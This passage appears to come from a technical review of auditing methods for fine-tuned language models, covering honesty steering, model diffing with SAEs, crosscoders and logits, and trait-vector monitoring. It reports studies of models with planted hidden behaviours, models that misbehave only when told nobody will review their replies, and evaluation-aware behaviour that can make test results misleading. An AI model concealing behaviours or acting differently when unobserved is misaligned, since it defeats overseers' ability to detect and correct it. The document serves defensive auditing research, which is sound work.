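Honesty steering did badly partly because of how the researchers built and applied the vector. They took the difference in activations between one honest and one deceptive answer at the last token, and added it to every token. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues, 2026) used 50 scenarios in which the model had supposedly made a mistake, such as overlooking a security hole, and a user asked about it. The model answered each one both when instructed to be truthful and when instructed to deflect. A linear classifier trained on the averaged activations gave the honesty direction, which was close to the difference of means used for trait vectors.

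They also steered only where the activations looked dishonest. With v for the honesty direction scaled to length 1, one version computes the projection h · v at each token and compares it with a threshold m. If the projection is lower, it moves the activation to a target value s:

h ← h + (s − h · v)v, if h · v < m

With a threshold of m = 2 and with s = 6, a token with a projection of −1 moves to 6, while a token with a projection of 3 does not change. A second version reflects activations below the threshold across it, so at its basic strength the first token would move to 2 × 2 − (−1) = 5.

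On AuditBench's synthetic-document models, the agent found the hidden behaviour in about 83 to 91 per cent of runs with these tools. The rate was 42 to 44 per cent without steering and 35 to 39 per cent with the original honesty tool. Herbster and colleagues credit both the new training scenarios and the selective steering, but the result doesn't separate their effects.

This suggests a use for trait vectors beyond projection. The auditor has to specify honesty as the trait but doesn't have to specify the behaviour, because the model describes it. A single direction from the original model worked on all these fine-tunes, which is further evidence that trait vectors remain useful for steering after fine-tuning.

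The gain over other tools is smaller than the gain over the old vector. On the same two groups of models, AuditBench's best black-box tool had already reached 86.6 and 82.6 per cent. The new vector was also not tested on transcript-distilled models. Those models learn from examples, so they may have no description of their behaviour to disclose, unlike models trained on 40,000 documents about their own behaviour. Every model tested had something to confess, so the results don't show whether the improved steering also produces false confessions.

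### Reading the replies

While checking their models, Sheshadri and colleagues found a change that nobody had planted, without using an SAE or a trait vector. They had a language model search 11,060 of the agent's transcripts for odd behaviour unrelated to the 14 targets. In about a fifth of them, the model under audit finished its reply and then wrote the user's next message. Nearly all of these transcripts came from models trained with KTO, whose training data was faulty. On average, 11.2 per cent of the training pairs mistakenly used a user's message as the ideal reply. The researchers corrected the data, retrained the models and repeated their experiments.

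Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, tested how far such reading can go. They gave two models the same 1,000 prompts from real chatbot users and compared the replies in two ways:

- In the baseline, a language model described the differences between each pair of replies. The researchers grouped similar descriptions together, and a language model summed up each group as a hypothesis, such as "model A gives more harmful advice".
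- In the SAE method, a separate "reader" model processed both sets of replies. The researchers picked the latents whose firing frequency differed most between the two sets and turned them into hypotheses.

This SAE is never run on the activations of the models being compared, so it can detect only changes that affect the text. It resembles the frozen reader described earlier, with a dictionary in place of a trait vector.

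A language model then judged each hypothesis on replies to 500 new prompts. Frequency is the share of prompts on which the described behaviour appeared, and accuracy is the share of those appearances that came from the model the hypothesis predicted. For a Qwen model fine-tuned on risky financial advice, the hypothesis about harmful advice had a frequency of 3.4 per cent, or 17 prompts, and an accuracy of 100 per cent. If the two measures had been combined, this hypothesis could have ranked below one about a trivial difference that appeared on every prompt.

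Overall, the two methods were about equally accurate and their hypotheses applied about equally often, but the hypotheses differed in how abstract they were. The baseline reported that the Qwen model gave "unethical, dangerous, or harmful" advice. The SAE method reported more connecting words, such as "as" and "or", in sentences that encouraged harmful actions. An auditor would have to interpret the second description before acting on it, but not the first.

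Only the baseline detected that the Qwen model's replies had become 86 per cent shorter, falling from an average of 495.8 tokens to 68.1. The SAE method may have missed this because its latents fire on individual tokens, and no single token marks a reply as short. The SAE method was better at detecting some specific patterns, such as talk of "aggressive" and "rapid growth" strategies.

Both methods failed to detect that a Gemma model had learned to assume its user was a woman. They detected only side effects of the fine-tuning, such as shorter and less detailed replies. Kempf and colleagues investigated the failure and found that the model had never stated the assumption in any of the replies. They think that access to the model's internals could plausibly have revealed it. An auditor has most reason to look at activations for this kind of change, but their experiment did not include that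 test.

They also compared two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, without access to either model's weights. Both methods found that the newer preview version used more tables and other structured formatting. A direct count confirmed this, with tables rising from 0.7 to 13.9 per cent of replies and typeset equations from 5.2 to 11.1 per cent. Only the SAE results explicitly included the extra mathematical notation. Google had not documented these differences, so the methods found real, though harmless, changes without a prior guess about what had changed.

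Scores like these cover only the differences a method reports, so they don't account for those it missed unless somebody already knows what changed, as with the Gemma model.

### Comparing predictions and weights

A language model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, before choosing one. Comparing logits before and after fine-tuning can reveal changes too small to show up in the replies. If fine-tuning raises the probability of "refund" from one in a million to one in 10,000, the word will still almost never appear, but its logit will have risen by about 4.6 relative to the others.

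Kocher and colleagues' Diff Mining runs ordinary web text through both models and records, at each position, the tokens whose logits rose most after fine-tuning. It then lists the tokens recorded most often. Diff Mining produced more relevant words than the Activation Difference Lens, and the same kind of agent that had tested the lens made better guesses with these lists. This held both for undiluted fine-tuning data and for data mixed with up to twice as much ordinary text. The lens had failed on the heavier mixtures, so some of the evidence that mixing appears to erase remains in the logits.

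The method can also separate several changes to the same model. The researchers make a table with a row for each position in the text and a column for each token, fill in the largest rises, and look for groups of tokens that tend to rise together. For a model trained on false facts about both baking and comments in computer code, one group concerned cakes and another concerned code but also included "Cake". A third consisted almost entirely of fragments in capital letters, which came from the headings of the training documents. Here a much simpler calculation did part of what a sparse dictionary does. On models with many planted biases, a single pass found words related to more than a third of the biases.

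*Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing*, a paper from the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, introduces two more methods that need no named behaviour. One of them, adversarial decoding, exaggerates differences in logits while the model writes. A simple way to do this is to replace the fine-tuned model's logit ℓ′ with

ℓ′ + β(ℓ′ − ℓ)

where ℓ is the original model's logit. Suppose "sorry" has a logit of 8 in both models, while "refund" has risen from 2 to 5. Normally "sorry" wins. With β = 2, "refund" gets 5 + 2 × 3 = 11 and wins instead. The method also worked without the original model, using a reference model with a safety prompt.

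The other method compares weights. It subtracts each of the original's weight matrices from the fine-tuned model's and splits the difference into components of decreasing size:

W′ − W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Here each σ is the size of a component, u is its output direction, and v is its input direction. Keeping only the first component isolates the strongest part of the change. This calculation uses no text, so in principle it can capture a behaviour whose trigger the auditor doesn't know.

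Both methods did much better than earlier ones on AuditBench's synthetic-document models, but the weight comparison stayed close to the baseline on transcript-distilled models. The improved honesty vector and the best black-box tools also succeeded most clearly on synthetic-document models, so a high score on those models is weak evidence that a method would detect unwanted behavior learned from conversations.

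### Teaching the model a suspected behaviour

Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, had some success with transcript-distilled models. Their idea is that a model with a hidden behaviour should need less training to show it openly. The auditor writes blatant examples of the suspected behaviour and fine-tunes the model on them, but updates only a small random share p of the trainable weights. The result is a ratio:

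R = (score after training a share p) / (score after training all of them)

If a judge scores the behaviour at 32 after partial training and 50 after full training, the ratio R is 0.64. The auditor compares this with the result for a model that doesn't have the behaviour, or for a behaviour that the model is unlikely to have. The share of training used has to be intermediate, because neither model learns anything if it is too small and both learn easily if it is too large.

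In a first test, five small models misbehaved only when their instructions said that nobody would review their replies. Ten attempts to expose the misbehaviour with prefilling or role-play worked no better on these models than on harmless controls. Training 5 per cent of the weights distinguished every model from its control.

The researchers then tested seven transcript-distilled AuditBench models, based on the smaller Qwen3-14B and trained with KTO. The method distinguished all seven from the original, most clearly with 10 to 20 per cent of the trainable weights. The researchers had selected models that showed their behaviour clearly, which probably made this easier, but the examples were only related to the hidden behaviour. For the model sceptical about AI regulation, for example, they were replies that dismissed a company's internal safety checks and urged rapid deployment.

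An auditor therefore has to name a behaviour, but can be somewhat wrong about it and needn't know what triggers it. For the customer-service model, examples of recklessly generous offers might be close enough to reveal the refunds. The work grows with the number of suspected behaviours, since each one took 70 short fine-tuning runs (seven shares, five repetitions and two models). Kane and colleagues say they have not compared the method with simpler ones in a realistic audit.

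### Both methods on the same models

A few studies have applied trait vectors and sparse dictionaries to the same models. Kassem and colleagues, as described earlier, found that their most important latent was only slightly aligned with the trait vectors. Jiralerspong and Bricken compared three trait vectors for a Llama model with all 131,072 latents of a crosscoder, to check that none of the vectors duplicated a latent. They then used the crosscoder to translate the sycophancy vector into one for a Qwen model, by averaging the latents' Qwen directions, each weighted by the cosine between the vector and that latent's Llama direction. The translated vector changed Qwen's behaviour much as the original had changed Llama's.

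The dictionary thus had enough information to rebuild a sycophancy vector from many latents. If fine-tuning moved a model along such a vector, each latent might change only a little, and an auditor who inspected latents one at a time could miss a change that a single projection would show clearly.

The only direct comparison is in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, where the seven-trait monitor missed far fewer dangerous checkpoints than monitors based on very small SAEs and wrongly flagged only about 5 of the 251 safe ones. It would rank a random dangerous checkpoint above a random safe one 98.9 per cent of the time. In 20 of 24 dangerous training runs, it raised the alarm by the time the behaviour crossed the danger threshold. It also did better than the seven directions along which the models' activations varied most.

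This is good evidence for projection when the auditor knows what to look for, but the audit was not blind. Nghiem and colleagues fitted every monitor to measured rates of emergent misalignment, so the latents could not reveal anything the researchers hadn't already named. AuditBench would allow a fairer comparison, since its models and the original Llama are public. The agent could receive projections onto a list of traits in one set of runs and a ranked list of the latents that had changed in another. None of these studies ran that test.

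## Studies of ordinary fine-tunes and released models

Every AuditBench model had a hidden behaviour that the researchers already knew about. Nobody has a known answer to check findings against for the customer-service model or for the models that companies release to the public. Researchers who compare ordinary models can still test whether a difference is real by steering with it or by measuring behaviour. It also matters whether they expected the difference before they looked.

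### What chat training changed in Gemma 2

Minder and colleagues counted the latents specific to the chat version of Gemma 2 2B and examined what those in the BatchTopK crosscoder represent.

Several relate to refusals. One fires on requests for harmful instructions. Another fires strongly when a user expresses dislike of French people, but not at all on a question about how to build a bomb. Others fire when the user states something false, leaves out information the model needs, or asks for an answer of a certain length. One responds to questions about feelings and experiences, especially the model's own. Its strength reaches 57 on "When were you scared?" but only 16 on "When are people scared?"

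Most of these are unsurprising given the purpose of chat training. Less obviously, about 40 per cent of the chat-specific latents fire mainly on template tokens, the markers that separate the user's messages from the model's. To test whether these markers matter, the researchers ran the later layers of the chat model on the original model's activations everywhere except at the markers, where they kept the chat model's own. This brought the predictions at least as close to the chat model's as adding the most chat-specific latents did. Plain web text contains no such markers, so an auditor who compared the customer-service model with its original only on web text could miss much of what had changed.

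The same kind of experiment shows how much the dictionary leaves out. When the researchers replaced the original model's reconstructed activations with the chat model's, this closed 78 per cent of the gap between the two models' predictions near the start of a reply and 59 per cent over whole replies. They then swapped in only the chat model's reconstruction error, the part of its activations that no latent describes. Compared with the reconstruction, this closed much less of the gap near the start of a reply but slightly more over whole replies. The crosscoder is therefore better at describing how a chat model begins its answer than what comes afterwards. A customer-service model's promise of a refund, for example, would probably come after the first few words, where the crosscoder's description is weaker.

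These experiments confirm that the latents matter as a group, but they don't establish the effect of any single latent, such as whether the one for false statements makes the model correct the user.

### A preference-tuned model and some small numbers

A company's fine-tune usually changes a model less than chat training does, and it often starts from a model that can already chat. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Boughorbel, Dalvi and colleagues, 2025) studies such a case. It compares Google's chat version of Gemma 2 9B with a version that other researchers trained further using SimPO, a method that teaches a model to favour the better of two answers.

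The SimPO version scored 20 points higher overall on LMArena, a site where users vote between the answers of two anonymous models. That lead corresponds to winning about 53 per cent of the votes. Correcting for style reduced the overall lead to 15 points and turned a 10-point lead in mathematics into a 12-point deficit. Boughorbel and colleagues wanted to know what had changed besides style.

Their first crosscoder compared the two models directly and had no latents specific to either. They suggest that SimPO adjusts how the model uses its existing representations and adds few new ones. The crosscoder's bias towards shared latents could produce the same result, and the experiment doesn't rule out either explanation. An auditor would naturally make this comparison between a model before and after one round of fine-tuning, but here it revealed no model-specific latents, even though voters could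 tell the two models apart.

The researchers then compared each model with the pretrained Gemma that both came from. This gave 113 latents specific to the chat model and 92 specific to the SimPO version. Claude 3 Opus described each latent from the texts that activated it most strongly, and the researchers sorted the descriptions into 30 categories within seven broad classes. They report the differences as changes in each category's share of the latents, and some of these look dramatic. Converting the shares back into counts makes them look much smaller:

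| Class or category | Chat model | SimPO version | Reported change in share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | 2 latents | 4 latents | +151.7% |
| Linguistic capabilities | 7 | 8 | +43.8% |
| Safety and content moderation | 18 | 19 | +32.8% |
| Specialised capabilities, such as code | 32 | 21 | −17.4% |
| Model's descriptions of itself | 9 | 4 | −44.1% |
| Hallucination detection | 4 | 1 | −68.5% |

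(The shares fit totals of 112 and 89 latents, so a few latents presumably dropped out before this step.)

The reported one-third increase in the safety category amounts to one extra latent, and the share rose mostly because the SimPO version had fewer latents in total. The larger percentage changes are no more reliable. If both sets of latents came from the same mix of categories, splits at least as uneven as 4 to 1 for hallucination detection and 2 to 4 for instruction following would each occur about one time in four. The two columns also come from separate crosscoders, and retraining a crosscoder, even on the same pair of models, can make some latents appear or disappear.

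Boughorbel and colleagues checked the results only against the LMArena scores, which partly agree. The lower style-corrected mathematics score fits the drop in specialised latents, but the coding score rose by 6 points. Instruction following had the largest increase in share, yet its style-corrected score rose by only 8 points, less than most others.

The apparent loss of hallucination detection would interest an auditor most, since nobody would intend it. It would also be easy to test, for instance by asking both models about people who don't exist and counting how often each one invents a biography. Boughorbel and colleagues did not run such a test, and they acknowledge that their analysis can't establish what caused the differences in performance, so their finding is best treated as a suggestion about what to test.

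### Released models from different companies

Jiralerspong and Bricken confirmed their findings much more carefully. They used their dedicated feature crosscoder to compare Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B with a DeepSeek model built on Qwen3-8B. Steering with some of the latents they found had striking effects:

| Model | Latent | Effect of adding it | Effect of subtracting it |
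|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen and DeepSeek | Alignment with the Chinese Communist Party | Propaganda-like answers about Tiananmen Square | More truthful answers |
| Llama | American exceptionalism | Strong claims of American superiority | Nothing notable |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Copyright refusal | Refusal to share a sandwich recipe, on copyright grounds | Attempts at copyrighted text, mostly invented |

The researchers steered with the party-alignment latent in Qwen and the exceptionalism latent in Llama on 30 prompts at a range of strengths, and had Claude Opus 4.1 rate the answers. Each latent strongly affected its own model and had almost no effect on the other. To test whether the latents represented propaganda or national pride in general, they also asked about other countries. The steered models still brought up the Chinese Communist Party or the United States.

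Steering also revealed more about one latent in GPT-OSS-20B than its automatic label did. The label was "OpenAI", which gives the subject but not the latent's effect. When the researchers added the latent, the model said that it was ChatGPT.

The political latents were unsurprising, because earlier research had shown that a DeepSeek model refused to discuss topics sensitive to the Chinese Communist Party. Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026), a blog post about the crosscoder research, nevertheless presents the party-alignment latent as an example of an "unknown unknown". The copyright latent is a better example because it did surprise the researchers. Even so, this difference is visible in the models' replies. When asked for song lyrics, GPT-OSS-20B often refuses, while the DeepSeek model tries to supply them. The crosscoder was useful because it gave the researchers a reason to test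 this.

Most of the latents that the crosscoder flagged produced no useful finding, and according to Anthropic one comparison can flag thousands. The method also doesn't show whether a difference came from deliberate training or arose from the data by accident. A latent specific to Qwen shows only that Llama has no matching direction, and Llama may still represent the concept in another way.

The post suggests using the crosscoder to monitor a model as its developer updates it. The goal is sensible, but updates are often fine-tunes, and mirror features can make fine-tunes difficult for this crosscoder. As of March 2026, Anthropic had not applied the crosscoder to frontier models.

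Jiralerspong and Bricken mention that Anthropic used model diffing to track evaluation-aware behaviour over the course of Claude Sonnet 4.5's training. They cite the model's system card, a report Anthropic published with it in 2025. A model is evaluation-aware if it recognises that it is being tested, which can make its test results misleading. An auditor of the customer-service model would want a similar comparison between checkpoints of one model before release. Jiralerspong and Bricken's brief mention doesn't say whether the results changed any decision.

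### Trait shifts in models that give advice

On the projection side, *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* offers something the crosscoder studies lack, human ratings of the replies. Kumar and colleagues started from Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, an open chat model that tended to reassure everyone who asked it for personal advice. They wanted it to challenge people when the situation called for it, and tried several kinds of training:

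- *Human imitation* taught the model to copy advice that people had written online.
- *Guided imitation* taught it to copy model-written replies, chosen because their approach was closest to the human advice.
- *Guided imitation with reinforcement learning* continued from the guided model and rewarded replies that a judge model considered good advice.

The researchers had the original model read all the replies (the frozen reader) and projected the shifts onto seven trait vectors. In two blinded studies, people with experience of giving advice then compared the replies with those of the original model:

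| | Human imitation | Guided imitation | Guided imitation with reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest trait shifts, in standard deviations | Impolite +2.4, apathetic +2.1 | All within about 0.3 | All within about 0.3 |
| Perceived harm, on a scale from 1 to 7 | +1.06 to +1.20 | +0.02 | +0.21 |
| Preferred to the original for immediate appeal | 23–25% | 51.6% | 49.5% |
| Preferred to the original for longer-term help | 25–26% | 52.7% | 56.3% |

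The ratings for human imitation cover three versions of it, while the trait shifts are for the simplest one. They also come from the first study, which had different raters and a different set of replies, so the columns are not exactly comparable. Still, the model that moved furthest towards "impolite" and "apathetic" was also one that raters disliked and considered harmful. An auditor would have been right to investigate these shifts, which included 1.5 standard deviations towards "evil" even though the training data was ordinary advice from strangers.

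Small shifts in trait projection were less informative. After guided imitation, the model pushed back in about 43 per cent of the situations that called for it, up from about 16 per cent, but its projection onto the sycophancy vector moved by only 0.02 standard deviations. The version with reinforcement learning also did better on a separate sycophancy test, where its emotional validation of users fell from 4.36 to 3.57 and its acceptance of their framing from 4.68 to 3.92, both on five-point scales. Its sycophancy projection still stayed within about 0.3. These changes were intended and improved the advice. But if the projection barely moved despite such a large fall in flattery, an auditor shouldn't count on it to reveal an equally large rise in the customer-service model.

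The trait readings may also have missed a rise in perceived harm. Raters thought the advice from the model with reinforcement learning was slightly more likely to leave someone worse off, while the trait readings showed little change and the judge models predicted less harm. The evidence for this rise is weak because the analysis was exploratory, the increase was 0.21 points on a seven-point scale, and the interval corrected for multiple comparisons (0.007 to 0.399) barely excluded zero.

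### Two readings of the Assistant Axis

Kumar and colleagues also measured movement along the Assistant Axis. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) defines this direction as a model's average activation in its default assistant character minus its average activation while playing other roles. In Qwen 3 32B, traits such as "transparent" and "grounded" lie towards the assistant end, and "enigmatic" and "subversive" lie towards the other.

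With the frozen reader, the models trained on human advice moved about half a standard deviation away from the assistant end. The fine-tune mentioned earlier, which was produced by guided imitation, moved by only −0.06 with the frozen reader but by about −0.63 when it processed its own replies (the checkpoint reader). An auditor who saw only the frozen-reader figure would conclude that nothing had happened, while one who saw only the checkpoint-reader figure might report that the model was losing its assistant character.

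Together, the figures indicate that the replies remained about as assistant-like as before, while the model's processing of them changed. Kumar and colleagues found some support for a third possible explanation, besides a hidden tendency or a rearrangement of the model's dimensions. The original model had written half of the candidate replies with a prompt that included guidance based on the human advice. Training on the selected replies may have taught the model to process a question as if similar guidance were present. The overall shift had a cosine of 0.39 with the effect of adding a related kind of guidance to the original model's prompt. For two models trained without guided replies, the cosine was close to zero. However, a cosine of 0.39 accounts for only about 15 per cent of the shift's squared length, and Kumar and colleagues caution that such a resemblance doesn't establish a cause.

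There is no evidence in the human ratings that this shift did harm. For guided imitation, none of the five ratings, including perceived harm, clearly differed from the original model's. But raters saw only single replies to requests for advice, and drift from the assistant character might appear in other settings, such as long conversations or role-play. The auditor should therefore report both figures, test the model in those settings, and extract the axis again from the fine-tuned model.

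A model's position on the axis may also be a poor indicator of the quality of its advice. When the researchers steered a model trained on human advice back towards the assistant end, contemptuous replies fell from about 4 per cent to 1 per cent, but the quality score hardly changed.

### Probes and dictionaries on the same models

Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, applied both kinds of reading to one set of ordinary fine-tunes. They trained three small open models with each of six methods (PPO, DPO, SimPO, ORPO, GRPO and KTO) that teach a model from judgements about which answers are better. They then measured the results in three ways:

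- A linear probe, trained separately for each model and layer, tried to distinguish preferred answers from rejected ones using the activations.
- An SAE trained on the original model tracked one "anchor" latent per model family, chosen mainly because it fired strongly.
- A crosscoder compared each fine-tune with its original and sorted the latents into those that had stayed the same, strengthened, weakened or rotated.

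The readings agreed best on ORPO in the Llama and Qwen models. The probes became less accurate, the anchor latent fired much less, and many shared latents in the crosscoder weakened. The models' answers also got so much worse that an auditor would hardly have needed to examine activations to notice. On a standard test of conversation, the Llama model's score fell from 6.33 to 2.12 out of 10 and the Qwen model's from 7.35 to 5.41.

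The DPO results were harder to interpret. The probes again became less accurate for Llama and Qwen, and shared latents in the crosscoder rotated, but the anchor latents showed no drop like the one under ORPO. The conversation scores rose very slightly. Either the probes had detected a real change that the test didn't measure, or the information about preferences had moved to a form that linear probes decode less accurately, with no effect on the answers. Sinha and colleagues did not steer with the directions or remove any of them, so their experiments can't show which explanation is right.

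KTO and ORPO both left a large share of latents in common with the original model, but probe accuracy rose with KTO and fell with ORPO. The number of shared latents therefore did not indicate whether training had helped or harmed the model's representation of preferences. ORPO's effect also varied by model family. In SmolLM3, the third model, it left the anchor latent at about its original strength.

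This is weak evidence about how trait vectors compare with a good dictionary. The researchers retrained the probe for each model, so it tested whether information about preferences was still available, whereas projection measures movement along a fixed direction. They trained the SAEs on only 200,000 tokens, about a thousandth of the number used for the Delta-Crosscoder. The description of the SAEs is also inconsistent, since it gives a dictionary size of 4,096 but numbers the anchor latents as high as 15,132.

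### Estimating what was missed

Steering and behavioural tests can confirm a difference once it is found, and the crosscoder work on released models shows that this can be done without planted behaviours. The miss rate for ordinary models can't be calculated because the total number of real differences is unknown, though some of these studies show that differences were missed.

Jiralerspong and Bricken retrained their crosscoder on Llama and Qwen with different random starting points and different numbers of model-specific latents. The general latent for party alignment appeared in all five runs, and the one for American exceptionalism appeared in four. Latents for narrower subjects, such as Taiwan's sovereignty and Hong Kong's political status, appeared in only two or three, so an auditor who trained one crosscoder could easily have missed them. A standard crosscoder found only one, less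 model-specific version of the party-alignment latent.

An auditor can use such reruns to estimate roughly how many differences a run missed, with a method ecologists use to count animals. Suppose one run yields 30 confirmed differences and another yields 24, with 20 in common. The second run found two thirds of the first run's 30. If it also found two thirds of all the differences, there are 24 ÷ ⅔ = 36 in total, and the first run missed about six. This assumes that every difference is equally easy to find. In practice, prominent differences tend to appear in every run and some subtle ones in none, so the true number missed is probably higher.

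The auditor can also plant a change under realistic conditions. For the customer-service model, the auditor would fine-tune a copy of the original on the same support conversations, plus a few in which the assistant promises free delivery, and check whether the audit finds the promise. Repeating this with changes of different kinds and sizes would give a miss rate for that company's type of fine-tune, but only for changes someone thought to plant.
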